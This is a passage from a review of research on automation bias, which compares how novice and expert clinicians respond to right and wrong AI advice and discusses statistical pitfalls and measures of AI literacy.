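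To find out whether self-confidence helps people resist automation bias, researchers would need to measure people's confidence and accuracy on one set of questions without an aid, then give them both right and wrong automated advice on another set. They would also have to separate people's average confidence from how well their confidence tracks their accuracy.

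## Experiments comparing novices with experts

Researchers mostly use reader studies to test whether actual expertise, rather than belief in one's own expertise, protects people from automation bias. In these studies, professionals with different amounts of experience judge the same cases, usually medical images, with advice from an aid that is wrong on some of them. The researchers know the right answers from laboratory tests, further scans or the agreement of senior specialists, so they can compare how often novices and experts make errors when the advice is wrong.

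The most informative reader studies also have participants judge the cases without the aid, since an expert may get a case right despite wrong advice simply because the case was easy.

### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran a widely cited study with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how strongly a mammogram suggests cancer, which guides what doctors do next. A computer displayed a suggested category for each mammogram. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

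The researchers divided the radiologists into three groups. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the average time each group had spent interpreting mammograms.

| | Inexperienced (11 readers) | Moderately experienced (11) | Very experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Right category when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
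| Right category when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |

All three groups did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. In the 12 trials with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists got between two and three right on average, and the very experienced between five and six. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far the radiologists' ratings were biased when the suggested category was too high. The average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

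Based on a rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations, the division into three experience groups explains about 39% of the variance in accuracy on the wrong-advice trials, more than most questionnaire scores explain. This figure is probably too high for radiologists in general, because the study had few people with between one and ten years of experience and only five in the top group.

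Within each group, radiologists' scores varied about as much as they would by chance. The standard deviations were 14.0, 11.6 and 9.1 percentage points. If everyone in a group had been equally likely to answer correctly, 12 cases would have produced standard deviations of roughly 12, 12 and 14 points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that radiologists of similar experience differ in susceptibility to automation bias, although 12 cases are too few to rule out a difference.

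According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten but rated their own skill at BI-RADS assessment at two. Under Lee and Moray's rule, in which reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, such ratings would predict heavy reliance.

The experiment had no unaided condition, as Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged. The differences in the table therefore combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 55% alone, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 35 points rather than 60. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the others.

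It is also unclear how far the result applies to real systems. A hospital would probably not keep a system that was wrong on 30% of cases. So many errors might have made readers more suspicious than usual, but the ten correct suggestions at the start gave them a reason to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies results from simulated reading experiments, and from trials without the necessary comparison, as signals to be confirmed rather than demonstrated effects.

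An experiment with a real system found much smaller changes. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents with three to 12 months of experience in breast imaging read 112 examinations. Four weeks later, they saw the same images again, along with their earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI program. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings. Of the breasts that experts considered suspicious, the residents put 72.0% in a suspicious category at first and 82.3% after seeing the AI output.

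These residents had about as much experience as Dratsch and colleagues' novices, but the two results are not directly comparable because Cîrlig and colleagues planted no errors and their residents had already committed to an answer. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat a 60-point difference as a measure of how much an AI system would harm novices in ordinary work.

### Experiments with an unaided comparison

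Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. The nine readers were three residents with a year or less in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. Each judged 20 scans twice, once with the program and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the program had made a genuine error, marking something harmless, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm.

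The residents were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements of the falsely marked arteries without the program, but in only seven with it. The moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, not a significant change, and the very experienced stayed at 19. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI scan nine times without the program and 21 times with it, while the other two groups' recommendations hardly changed.

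All three groups started from almost the same level, so finding these arteries easier to judge does not by itself explain why the very experienced readers resisted the false marks. They evidently used the program to some extent, since they took 118 seconds per scan with it and 154 without it. This is good evidence that experience can change how people respond to wrong advice, but each group had only three readers, so one unusually suggestible resident could account for much of the difference.

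The residents also gained most from the program. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with its help, while the other groups had already found at least 94% alone. But the share of aneurysm-free patients whom the residents correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although this change was not significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, likewise reports that non-specialists and resident doctors may benefit from assistance while being more prone to accept it uncritically, but only three of the included studies suggested that vulnerability differs by role or experience.

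A much larger experiment produced different results on the effect of experience. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had invented these probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

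| Accuracy | Medical students | Doctors, up to 5 years' work | Doctors, 6–10 years | Doctors, 11 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-advice photographs, alone | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Wrong-advice photographs, with the AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Right-advice photographs, alone | 69% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Right-advice photographs, with the AI | 83% | 81% | 83% | 87% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points in every group, and the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell the most. On the three photographs with wrong advice, these doctors led the students by 21 points before seeing the AI's advice and by 19 points afterwards. Their advantage therefore came almost entirely from being better at reading eardrums, not from handling the advice better.

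Hedman and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often. They divided the number of right answers that doctors gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept. This ratio was 0.9 for the most experienced doctors and 1.2 for the least experienced, so the two groups gave up about 47% and 55% of their right answers, respectively. This is consistent with the table, because a group that starts with more right answers can lose more percentage points while giving up a smaller share. But the difference is modest and based on only three photographs.

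Taken together, participants were no more responsive to good advice than to bad. They gave up 54% of their right answers when the AI wrongly disagreed and corrected 51% of their wrong answers when it rightly disagreed. Some of these changes would have happened without any advice, since participants also gave up 9% of the right answers that the AI agreed with.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI model, followed by the model's diagnosis. The model had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the model was wrong and, among the students, when the X-ray showed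 an abnormality. Each participant judged only three examinations, and so received wrong advice about once on average. The results can therefore be used to compare the two groups, but not to identify which members of either group are prone to automation bias.

### What years of service stand for

A radiologist with ten years of service usually has more skill at the task, more authority and more responsibility than a resident, and may also have more experience with automated aids. Reader studies usually group people by years of service or job title, so a difference in automation bias between groups could come from any of these factors.

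Novices and experts can also differ in ways other than experience. In the study of aneurysms, the three very experienced readers were all men aged 36 to 50, and the three inexperienced ones were all women aged 26 to 30. The meaning of "experience" also varies. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average. This presumably covers their whole careers, as they had spent fewer than 11 years interpreting mammograms.

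Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared trainees with other trainees, which reduces the difference in seniority. They tested 20 radiology residents. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast radiology. The residents read 15 written case descriptions that ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was either consistent with the case or wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points.

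The early-stage residents chose the right next step for the patient in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of those cases, respectively. In malignant cases with a wrong estimate, the early-stage residents chose correctly 48% of the time and the advanced residents 96%. Advanced residents had about one-eleventh the odds of adopting the AI's error (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30).

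Few other experiments show such strong protection. The materials probably contributed, because the cases described the findings in words, and a resident who knew what those findings implied could see that the estimate was far off without having to spot anything in an image. The advanced residents had also been in training longer, so the placement may not be what protected them. The statistical model included only training level and type of case as predictors, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the placement from that of time in training. But knowledge of breast imaging is a more likely cause than seniority, since neither group included senior doctors.

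In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested 105 doctors, with an average of 13 years' experience, on a task where medical knowledge could not help. The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors saw the outcome after each decision.

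The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Treating the second group less often was reasonable at first, but they did not learn from the results. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the doctors did not notice that either.

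Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern among anonymous internet users. They did not test lay people and doctors side by side, so they could have missed a small difference. Even so, being a doctor gave no obvious protection without relevant knowledge to check the AI against. The doctors' general attitudes to AI did not significantly change how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions, which fits the weak results for attitude questionnaires.

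The effect of experience with aids is harder to isolate. It could reduce automation bias in people who have seen an aid fail and may know when to doubt it, or increase it in those who have mostly seen the aid succeed and may stop checking. Professional pilots have long experience of both flying and automation, yet those in the early cockpit experiments also made omission and commission errors. Pilots mostly see automation work properly, which gives them little practice in catching its mistakes.

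People who are skilled at a task but have little experience of AI can also be susceptible to automation bias. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment by Taib and colleagues with readers who had considerable experience of mammography but limited exposure to AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. When they used the tool, the median share they detected of the 14 cancers it had missed fell from 71% to 39%. But they correctly cleared 39% of 14 cancer-free mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when working alone.

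These skilled readers therefore made omission errors without becoming more prone to commission errors. One possible reason, suggested by eye tracking, is that they fixed their gaze on slightly fewer points per second (0.44 against 0.47), and for slightly less time at each, when the AI had missed a cancer. A false mark draws an expert's attention to something they can then reject, but the AI gives no prompt to look at an abnormality it has missed. Kim and colleagues measured bias only with false marks, so their neuroradiologists' resistance may not extend to aneurysms that a program misses.

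Taib and colleagues had no novice group, so their results cannot show how much skill helps. Hall also reports the radiologist Paola Clauser's concern that experienced colleagues used to a well-performing system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. If so, experience with an aid could make people more vulnerable even as their skill at the task improves.

Seniority can also affect what people do without changing what they believe. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding marked by the AI, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences. In a reader study, the resulting recommendation would count as influence from the AI, although it would come from fear of liability rather than misplaced trust.

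### Resisting wrong advice or resisting all advice

Experts could make fewer commission errors because they can tell when the aid is wrong, or because they follow less advice of any kind, like Reviewer B in the payment-fraud example. People who merely considered themselves experts followed less advice of any kind in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by checking how often experts follow correct advice.

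Dratsch and colleagues' results favour the first explanation. When the suggestion was right, all three groups gave the right category, and so agreed with the suggestion, about 80% of the time. This suggests that the very experienced radiologists were not rejecting advice in general. The very experienced radiologists gave the right category on 45.5% of wrong-advice trials, so they followed at most 54.5% of the wrong suggestions, and their discrimination was at least 28 percentage points. The inexperienced radiologists may have followed as many as 80% of the wrong suggestions, in which case their discrimination was about zero.

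The residents who read written cases also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave correct estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while the medians for early-stage residents were 4 and 3. Residents with more training trusted correct estimates more and wrong ones less, rather than being more suspicious of AI in general. In the eardrum experiment, the most experienced doctors gained 16 points from correct advice, about as much as everyone else.

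Specialists also accept correct advice when it contradicts them. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye. Participants said whether they suspected a collapsed lung, saw the output of an AI that was always right, and then said whether they would order a CT scan. When they had overlooked a subtle case, they chose to order a scan 62.2% of the time after seeing the AI's alert. The shift towards ordering scans was significant at every level of seniority, including among specialists. However, the questions before and after the alert differed, so the wording may have caused part of the shift.

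The results of other studies look more like a general resistance to advice among experts. In a preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a program that highlights relevant behaviour in children's medical records and suggests whether the child has autism. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the program was right and never when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 56% of the time when the program was right and 67% when it was wrong. They did no better when the program was right, as one would expect if they were paying little attention to its advice.

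However, the percentages imply that participants made only ten decisions with wrong advice, and that trainees got none of four right while trained clinicians got four of six. A couple of different answers would have changed the result considerably.

The best evidence of experts neglecting correct advice comes from Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. They had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become cancerous. They reported how often the endoscopists changed their first answers after seeing an AI system's output.

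| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, without the AI | 68% | 71% |
| Wrong first answer corrected after right advice | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right first answer abandoned after wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The experts corrected fewer of their mistakes than the novices did when the AI was right, but they gave up about the same share of right answers when it was wrong. Experience seems to have reduced the AI's benefit without reducing its harm. In interviews, endoscopists who had disregarded the AI often could say only that it "did not feel right".

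Roser and colleagues also report two significant differences in cases where the AI was right. Experts were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, and non-experts were more likely to change a wrong answer to a right one. Both results have the same *p*-value (.042) and, judging from the counts, seem to be one comparison described twice. Five of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, against six of the non-experts' 76. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a *p*-value of about .06. The counts also don't quite fit the study's description of four experts. At 48 videos each, four people could have given 192 first answers without the AI, but the counts include 282.

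These experts may have had no protection from wrong advice because, without the AI, they were only 3 percentage points more accurate than the non-experts (first row of the table) and so were hardly better able to recognise its errors. In the eardrum experiment, on the photographs that came with wrong advice, the most experienced doctors were 21 points more accurate than the students without the advice and kept most of that lead with it. An expert's title or years of service may therefore matter less than whether the expert could have got that case right alone.

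## Studies that measure the same professional with and without AI

Experiments that compare novices with experts usually give one result per group. When the same professional judges many cases both with and without AI, researchers can subtract one score from the other to calculate AI's effect on that person. They can then examine how much these effects vary between people and whether anything known beforehand, such as years of experience, predicts them.

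The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. Most of them read some patients' X-rays with an AI system's predictions and other patients' without. A group of 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart, sometimes with the predictions and sometimes without. For each possible finding, such as fluid around the lungs, the AI showed a probability that it was present, and the radiologists gave their own using a slider. Because many of these findings have no definitive test, the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

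Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) used data from this experiment to estimate the effect of AI on each of 140 radiologists. The data covered 324 patients and 15 findings.

### How much the effects differed

Yu and colleagues scored each answer by its distance from the specialists' average. If the specialists put the probability of a finding at 95% and a radiologist put it at 80%, the error was 15 points. The effect of AI on a radiologist was the average error without it minus the average error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

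The effects ranged from −1.295 to 1.440 points, with the middle half of the radiologists spanning 0.797. These numbers are small partly because most patients don't have most of the 15 findings, and radiologists are usually close to right when a finding is absent. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, with the middle half spanning 1.95. Radiologists therefore differed less in how much the AI helped them than in skill. The effects varied more, from −8.9 to 5.6 points, when radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all.

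Some of this variation must be luck, since a radiologist may happen to do badly on a few cases in one condition. Yu and colleagues allowed for this with empirical Bayes, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, and pulls noisier estimates further.

To see how well a perfect predictor could do, they then took the 136 radiologists who had completed a background survey and split them, in hindsight, at the median effect of AI. The AI reduced error by 0.472 points in the half it helped more and increased it by 0.357 in the other half, a difference of 0.828 before rounding. Sorting any list of numbers and cutting it in the middle produces two halves that differ, so the high statistical significance of this difference means little. The gap's persistence after the correction for luck is better evidence that the radiologists really differed, because the correction would have moved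 almost everyone close to the average if luck had caused nearly all the variation.

It is less certain that the differences last. Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read all their cases in a single session, so their results may partly reflect how they were working that day.

### Experience, subspecialty and use of AI

Yu and colleagues tried to predict the effects from three facts about each radiologist: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest radiology, and whether they had used AI tools before. They fitted a statistical model to half the radiologists, used it to predict the effects for the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

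| How the radiologists were divided | Reduction in error, group expected to gain less | Reduction in error, group expected to gain more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hindsight | −0.357 | 0.472 | 0.828 |
| By experience, subspecialty and AI use | 0.091 | 0.070 | −0.021 |

The radiologists for whom the model predicted larger gains had very slightly smaller ones. None of the three characteristics predicted the overall effect on its own. Previous use of AI seemed to predict the effect for one of the 15 findings, fluid in the lungs (*p* = .009), but this result was not significant after correction for testing 15 findings. Yu and colleagues also found no reliable predictor when they repeated the analysis with a measure of how well radiologists ranked patients with a finding above patients without it.

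Experience could still matter. Each estimate in the second row of the table has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.3 points. If the two estimates are independent, the data are consistent with a true difference of about 0.4 points in the expected direction, half the difference found by hindsight. The study is therefore good evidence that these characteristics do not explain most of the variation, but they could explain some of it.

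### Regression to the mean

When Yu and colleagues calculated skill and benefit from the same cases, the AI appeared to remove 0.357 points of error for every extra point a radiologist made without it. Weaker radiologists might be expected to benefit most, since they have more errors to correct, but regression to the mean can produce this pattern even if the AI helps nobody. Regression to the mean may also account for much of the change after He and colleagues' tutorial.

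Suppose four readers are equally skilled, with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect on any of them. Each reads two batches of cases without AI and one with it. Luck moves their errors without AI up or down by two points, while their errors with AI happen to be exactly 10.

| | Error on batch 1, no AI | Error on batch 2, no AI | Error with AI | Apparent benefit, using batch 1 | Apparent benefit, using batch 2 |
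|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Reader 2 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| Reader 3 | 8 | 12 | 10 | −2 | 2 |
| Reader 4 | 8 | 8 | 10 | −2 | −2 |

Readers 1 and 2 were unlucky on batch 1, which made them look both unskilled and in need of help. A researcher who has only that batch will conclude that they are weak readers whom the AI helps by two points each, and that Readers 3 and 4 are strong readers whom the AI harms.

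The solution, which Yu and colleagues call split sampling, is to measure skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. In the example, Readers 1 and 2 still look weak on batch 1, but the researcher now calculates the benefit from batch 2. One of them appears to gain two points and the other to lose two, so their average benefit is zero. The average for Readers 3 and 4 is also zero, so the false link between skill and benefit disappears.

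Yu and colleagues applied the same principle case by case, calculating the benefit on one case and measuring skill on the radiologist's other unaided cases. The link between skill and benefit was no longer significant. When each of the 15 findings was tested separately, the link was significant for three, but none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

Their derivation also shows that if AI helps everyone equally, calculating the slope from the same cases produces a false link, with a slope equal to the share of the variance in unaided error that is due to luck. In the example, all the variance is luck, so the slope is 1. In the real data, the slope was 0.309 before an adjustment for noise in the measure of skill raised it to 0.357. Luck alone could therefore have produced the whole result if it accounted for 31% of the variance.

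Radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it. With AI, the average error was 8.0 points for those with the lowest unaided errors and 14.9 points for those with the highest.

### Which claims about novices and experts this affects

Regression to the mean is most likely to mislead when researchers classify people as weak or strong by their scores on the same cases they use to calculate the benefit of AI. It is less of a problem when researchers group people by job title or years of service, because luck in the experiment does not affect either one. Luck can still distort the results of very small groups. For example, if the three residents in Kim and colleagues' study happened to do unusually badly without the program, the result exaggerates how much residents gain.

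Yu and colleagues' results on experience count more directly against the claim that AI helps junior professionals most than against the claim that experience protects people from wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists were more accurate than less experienced ones when the advice was wrong, whereas Yu and colleagues measured the effect of all the AI's predictions together, most of which were close to the specialists' judgement.

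### An overall effect can hide automation bias

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 X-rays alone and later with AI. With the AI, one changes ten wrong answers to right and ten right answers to wrong, while the other changes none. Overall accuracy stays the same for both, but only the first adopted any of the AI's errors. Overreliance and underreliance both reduce the overall benefit of AI, so a small benefit could result from either.

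The same problem applies to predictors. If experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better but also ignored more right advice, experience could be strongly related to automation bias but unrelated to the overall effect. Roser and colleagues found that expert endoscopists do sometimes make less use of right advice.

The effect of seeing the AI's prediction depended heavily on its accuracy. When a prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points away, their error rose by 16.8 points. All of these predictions overstated the probability that a finding was present. Predictions that were 20 to 40 points too high increased error by 2.9 points, but predictions that were too low by the same amount reduced it by 2.7.

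False reassurance may still be harmful. The AI may have made its mistakes on unusual X-rays, and radiologists may have tended to overestimate the same probabilities before seeing the AI's lower estimates. Yu and colleagues caution against using these results to infer how AI advice changes radiologists' thinking.

To measure automation bias individually, researchers would need to repeat this comparison for each radiologist, using only cases on which the AI was badly wrong. The experiment has far too few judgements of such cases. Only 371 involved a prediction more than 80 points off, fewer than three per radiologist, and some of those were made without AI, for comparison.

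### Earlier studies of prompts on mammograms

Researchers measured individual readers with and without computer assistance long before current AI systems. In a 2003 study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. All the mammograms had originally been judged negative, but 31 of the women later turned out to have cancer. The software marked the cancer site in 16 of these 31 cases. It also marked 73 of the 89 mammograms from women without cancer.

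With the marks, the radiologists detected cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2%. They also recalled healthy women for further tests in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. Seventeen of the 19 radiologists detected more cancers with the software, and all 19 increased their recall rate. The marks therefore made them all more willing to recall patients. This is mainly a change in how often they saw something suspicious, rather than in how well they distinguished good marks from bad ones.

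The size of the change seemed to vary greatly between radiologists, but luck could account for much of the range in cancers detected. The increase in recall rate ranged from 5% to 94% across all 19 radiologists, and the relative increase in cancers detected ranged from 11% to 88% among those who improved. The average radiologist found only ten cancers without the software, so one more would raise the total by about 10%. An 11% increase could be one extra cancer for someone who had found nine, and an 88% increase could be seven extra for someone who had found eight.

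Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, they argued that common ways of assessing computer aids can miss cases where the aid makes decisions worse. They reported that the prompts helped some readers and hindered others. An average across all readers would hide this because the gains and losses partly cancel out.

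Povyakalo and colleagues used stepwise regression, which adds and removes predictors according to how well they fit the data. This method can find unexpected patterns, but it also tends to pick up chance ones, so researchers would have to confirm the result with another sample of readers. As the four-reader example illustrates, they would also have to measure skill on separate cases to find out whether the prompts hindered skilled readers in particular.

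### How much weight radiologists give the AI

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On average, seeing its predictions brought their answers 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate.

On the two broad findings in the main analysis, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. About half would do better by chance even if the AI had no effect on anyone, so this figure alone is not evidence that the AI affects radiologists differently.

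The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a finding is present. In simplified form, it is:

final log-odds = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who combined the two sources correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, as long as the term for the AI's evidence included only what it added to the radiologist's own reading. In the model that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply those odds by eight. Giving both sources full weight would raise the probability to 67%, but the estimated weights would raise it to only 34%.

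Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They use "automation bias" more narrowly than usual, only for people who give the AI more weight than their own reading. The experiment shows how a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight on average can still adopt some of its errors.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a radiologist has already raised the probability because of a faint shadow, an AI prediction based on that shadow adds little new information, and treating it as independent counts the shadow twice. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them. Their decisions were also worse with the AI than without it when its predictions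 were in the uncertain middle range.

Radiologists who overstate their certainty can seem to underweight the AI more than they do. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after adjusting the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often the findings were present. After this adjustment, the radiologists gave almost equal weight to the AI (0.59) and their own reading (0.62).

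Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the weights for each radiologist separately and found that they varied. The weight a radiologist puts on the AI is closer to a measure of reliance than the overall effect, because it measures how far that radiologist moves towards the advice. But like an acceptance rate, it doesn't measure how well the radiologist tells right predictions from wrong ones.

How well people judge their own accuracy may predict the benefit of AI better than experience does. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Martin in which people with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. One would expect this from the example of Carla and Dan. But the outcome is again the overall gain, so it does not show whether well-calibrated people adopt fewer of an AI's errors or make better use of its right answers.

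## Surveys and training trials on AI literacy and familiarity

An employer can do little to change a worker's memory span or enjoyment of thinking, but it can teach people how AI systems work and fail. If AI literacy reduced automation bias, employers could train reviewers in it as well as select for it. It is hard to say whether literacy has this effect, partly because researchers use inconsistent measures of it.

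### Measures that can point in opposite directions

Some researchers ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI, and others test it. Some ask how often people use AI, and others record whether they have had formal training. One might expect these measures to correlate.

People who know more about AI don't always use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave 401 online workers a 17-question test of AI literacy and asked how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, such as image generators and writing assistants. People with higher scores reported less use (a correlation of about −.28, or 8% of the variance). Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, instead asked 199 people to rate their familiarity with seven items related to AI and chatbots. Those who rated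 themselves higher used chatbots more often (a correlation of .41, or 17% of the variance).

The two groups answered about different tools, which may explain some of the contrast. But people who use a chatbot every day will probably recognise the vocabulary and feel knowledgeable, even if they don't know how it produces answers. A test avoids that problem, but scores on the 17-question test correlated at .51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature, so the test partly measures general knowledge. A record of formal training shows only that someone took a course, and people who choose to take one may already be more interested in AI or more careful with it.

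Frequency of use is a weak predictor among professionals too. Feiyang Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' previous use of AI tools did not predict how much an AI system helped them overall.

### A survey experiment in nine countries

The best-known claim about AI literacy is that people who know a little about AI are more prone to automation bias than those who know nothing or a lot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who know nothing about AI to avoid it, beginners to think they understand it and rely on it too much, and well-informed people to fall in between. They compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident about it.

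Horowitz and Kahn tested the idea on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft, partly or wholly obscured, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

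An index of AI background, running from 0 to 1, combined three scores. Familiarity (40% of the index) was how much people had heard or read about AI. Experience (40%) covered programming and the use of applications that people recognised as using AI. Knowledge (20%) came from two quiz questions, which were so hard that only 25 people answered both correctly. The index therefore mostly measures exposure to AI, not tested knowledge.

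With other characteristics held at their averages, the predicted chance that a person would change their answer after AI advice rose and then fell:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background (whole index) | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |

The rise is about five percentage points for the whole index, and the fall is about nine, though the true fall is probably smaller. In the study's equation, AI background changes the log-odds of switching by 1.289 × index − 1.547 × index². The predicted chance of switching drops to 16% only at an index of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At that score, the predicted chance is about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

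In the same equation, switching peaks at an index of 0.42. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample, more exposure to AI went with more switching. Horowitz and Kahn's unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the average score of 0.23, so where the peak falls depends on the analysis.

A bigger problem is that switching is not the same as automation bias. Someone who switches may be correcting a mistake, and the analysis combines switches after right and wrong advice. It also includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so switching meant going against the AI. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing lose little accuracy by following advice that is right half the time, so it is unclear how much switching would be too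 much.

The survey also did not measure whether beginners overestimated their knowledge of AI, which the Dunning–Kruger explanation requires. (Overestimating one's skill at the task, which He and colleagues studied, is a different mistake and seems to reduce reliance.)

A supplementary analysis by Horowitz and Kahn comes closer to measuring discrimination. It covers people who scored below 60% in practice and then switched to the aid's answer. The share of these switches that were correct rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This would be a large improvement in judgment, but few people scored high on AI background, and the share also depends on how often people's first answers were wrong.

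### West Point cadets and the general public

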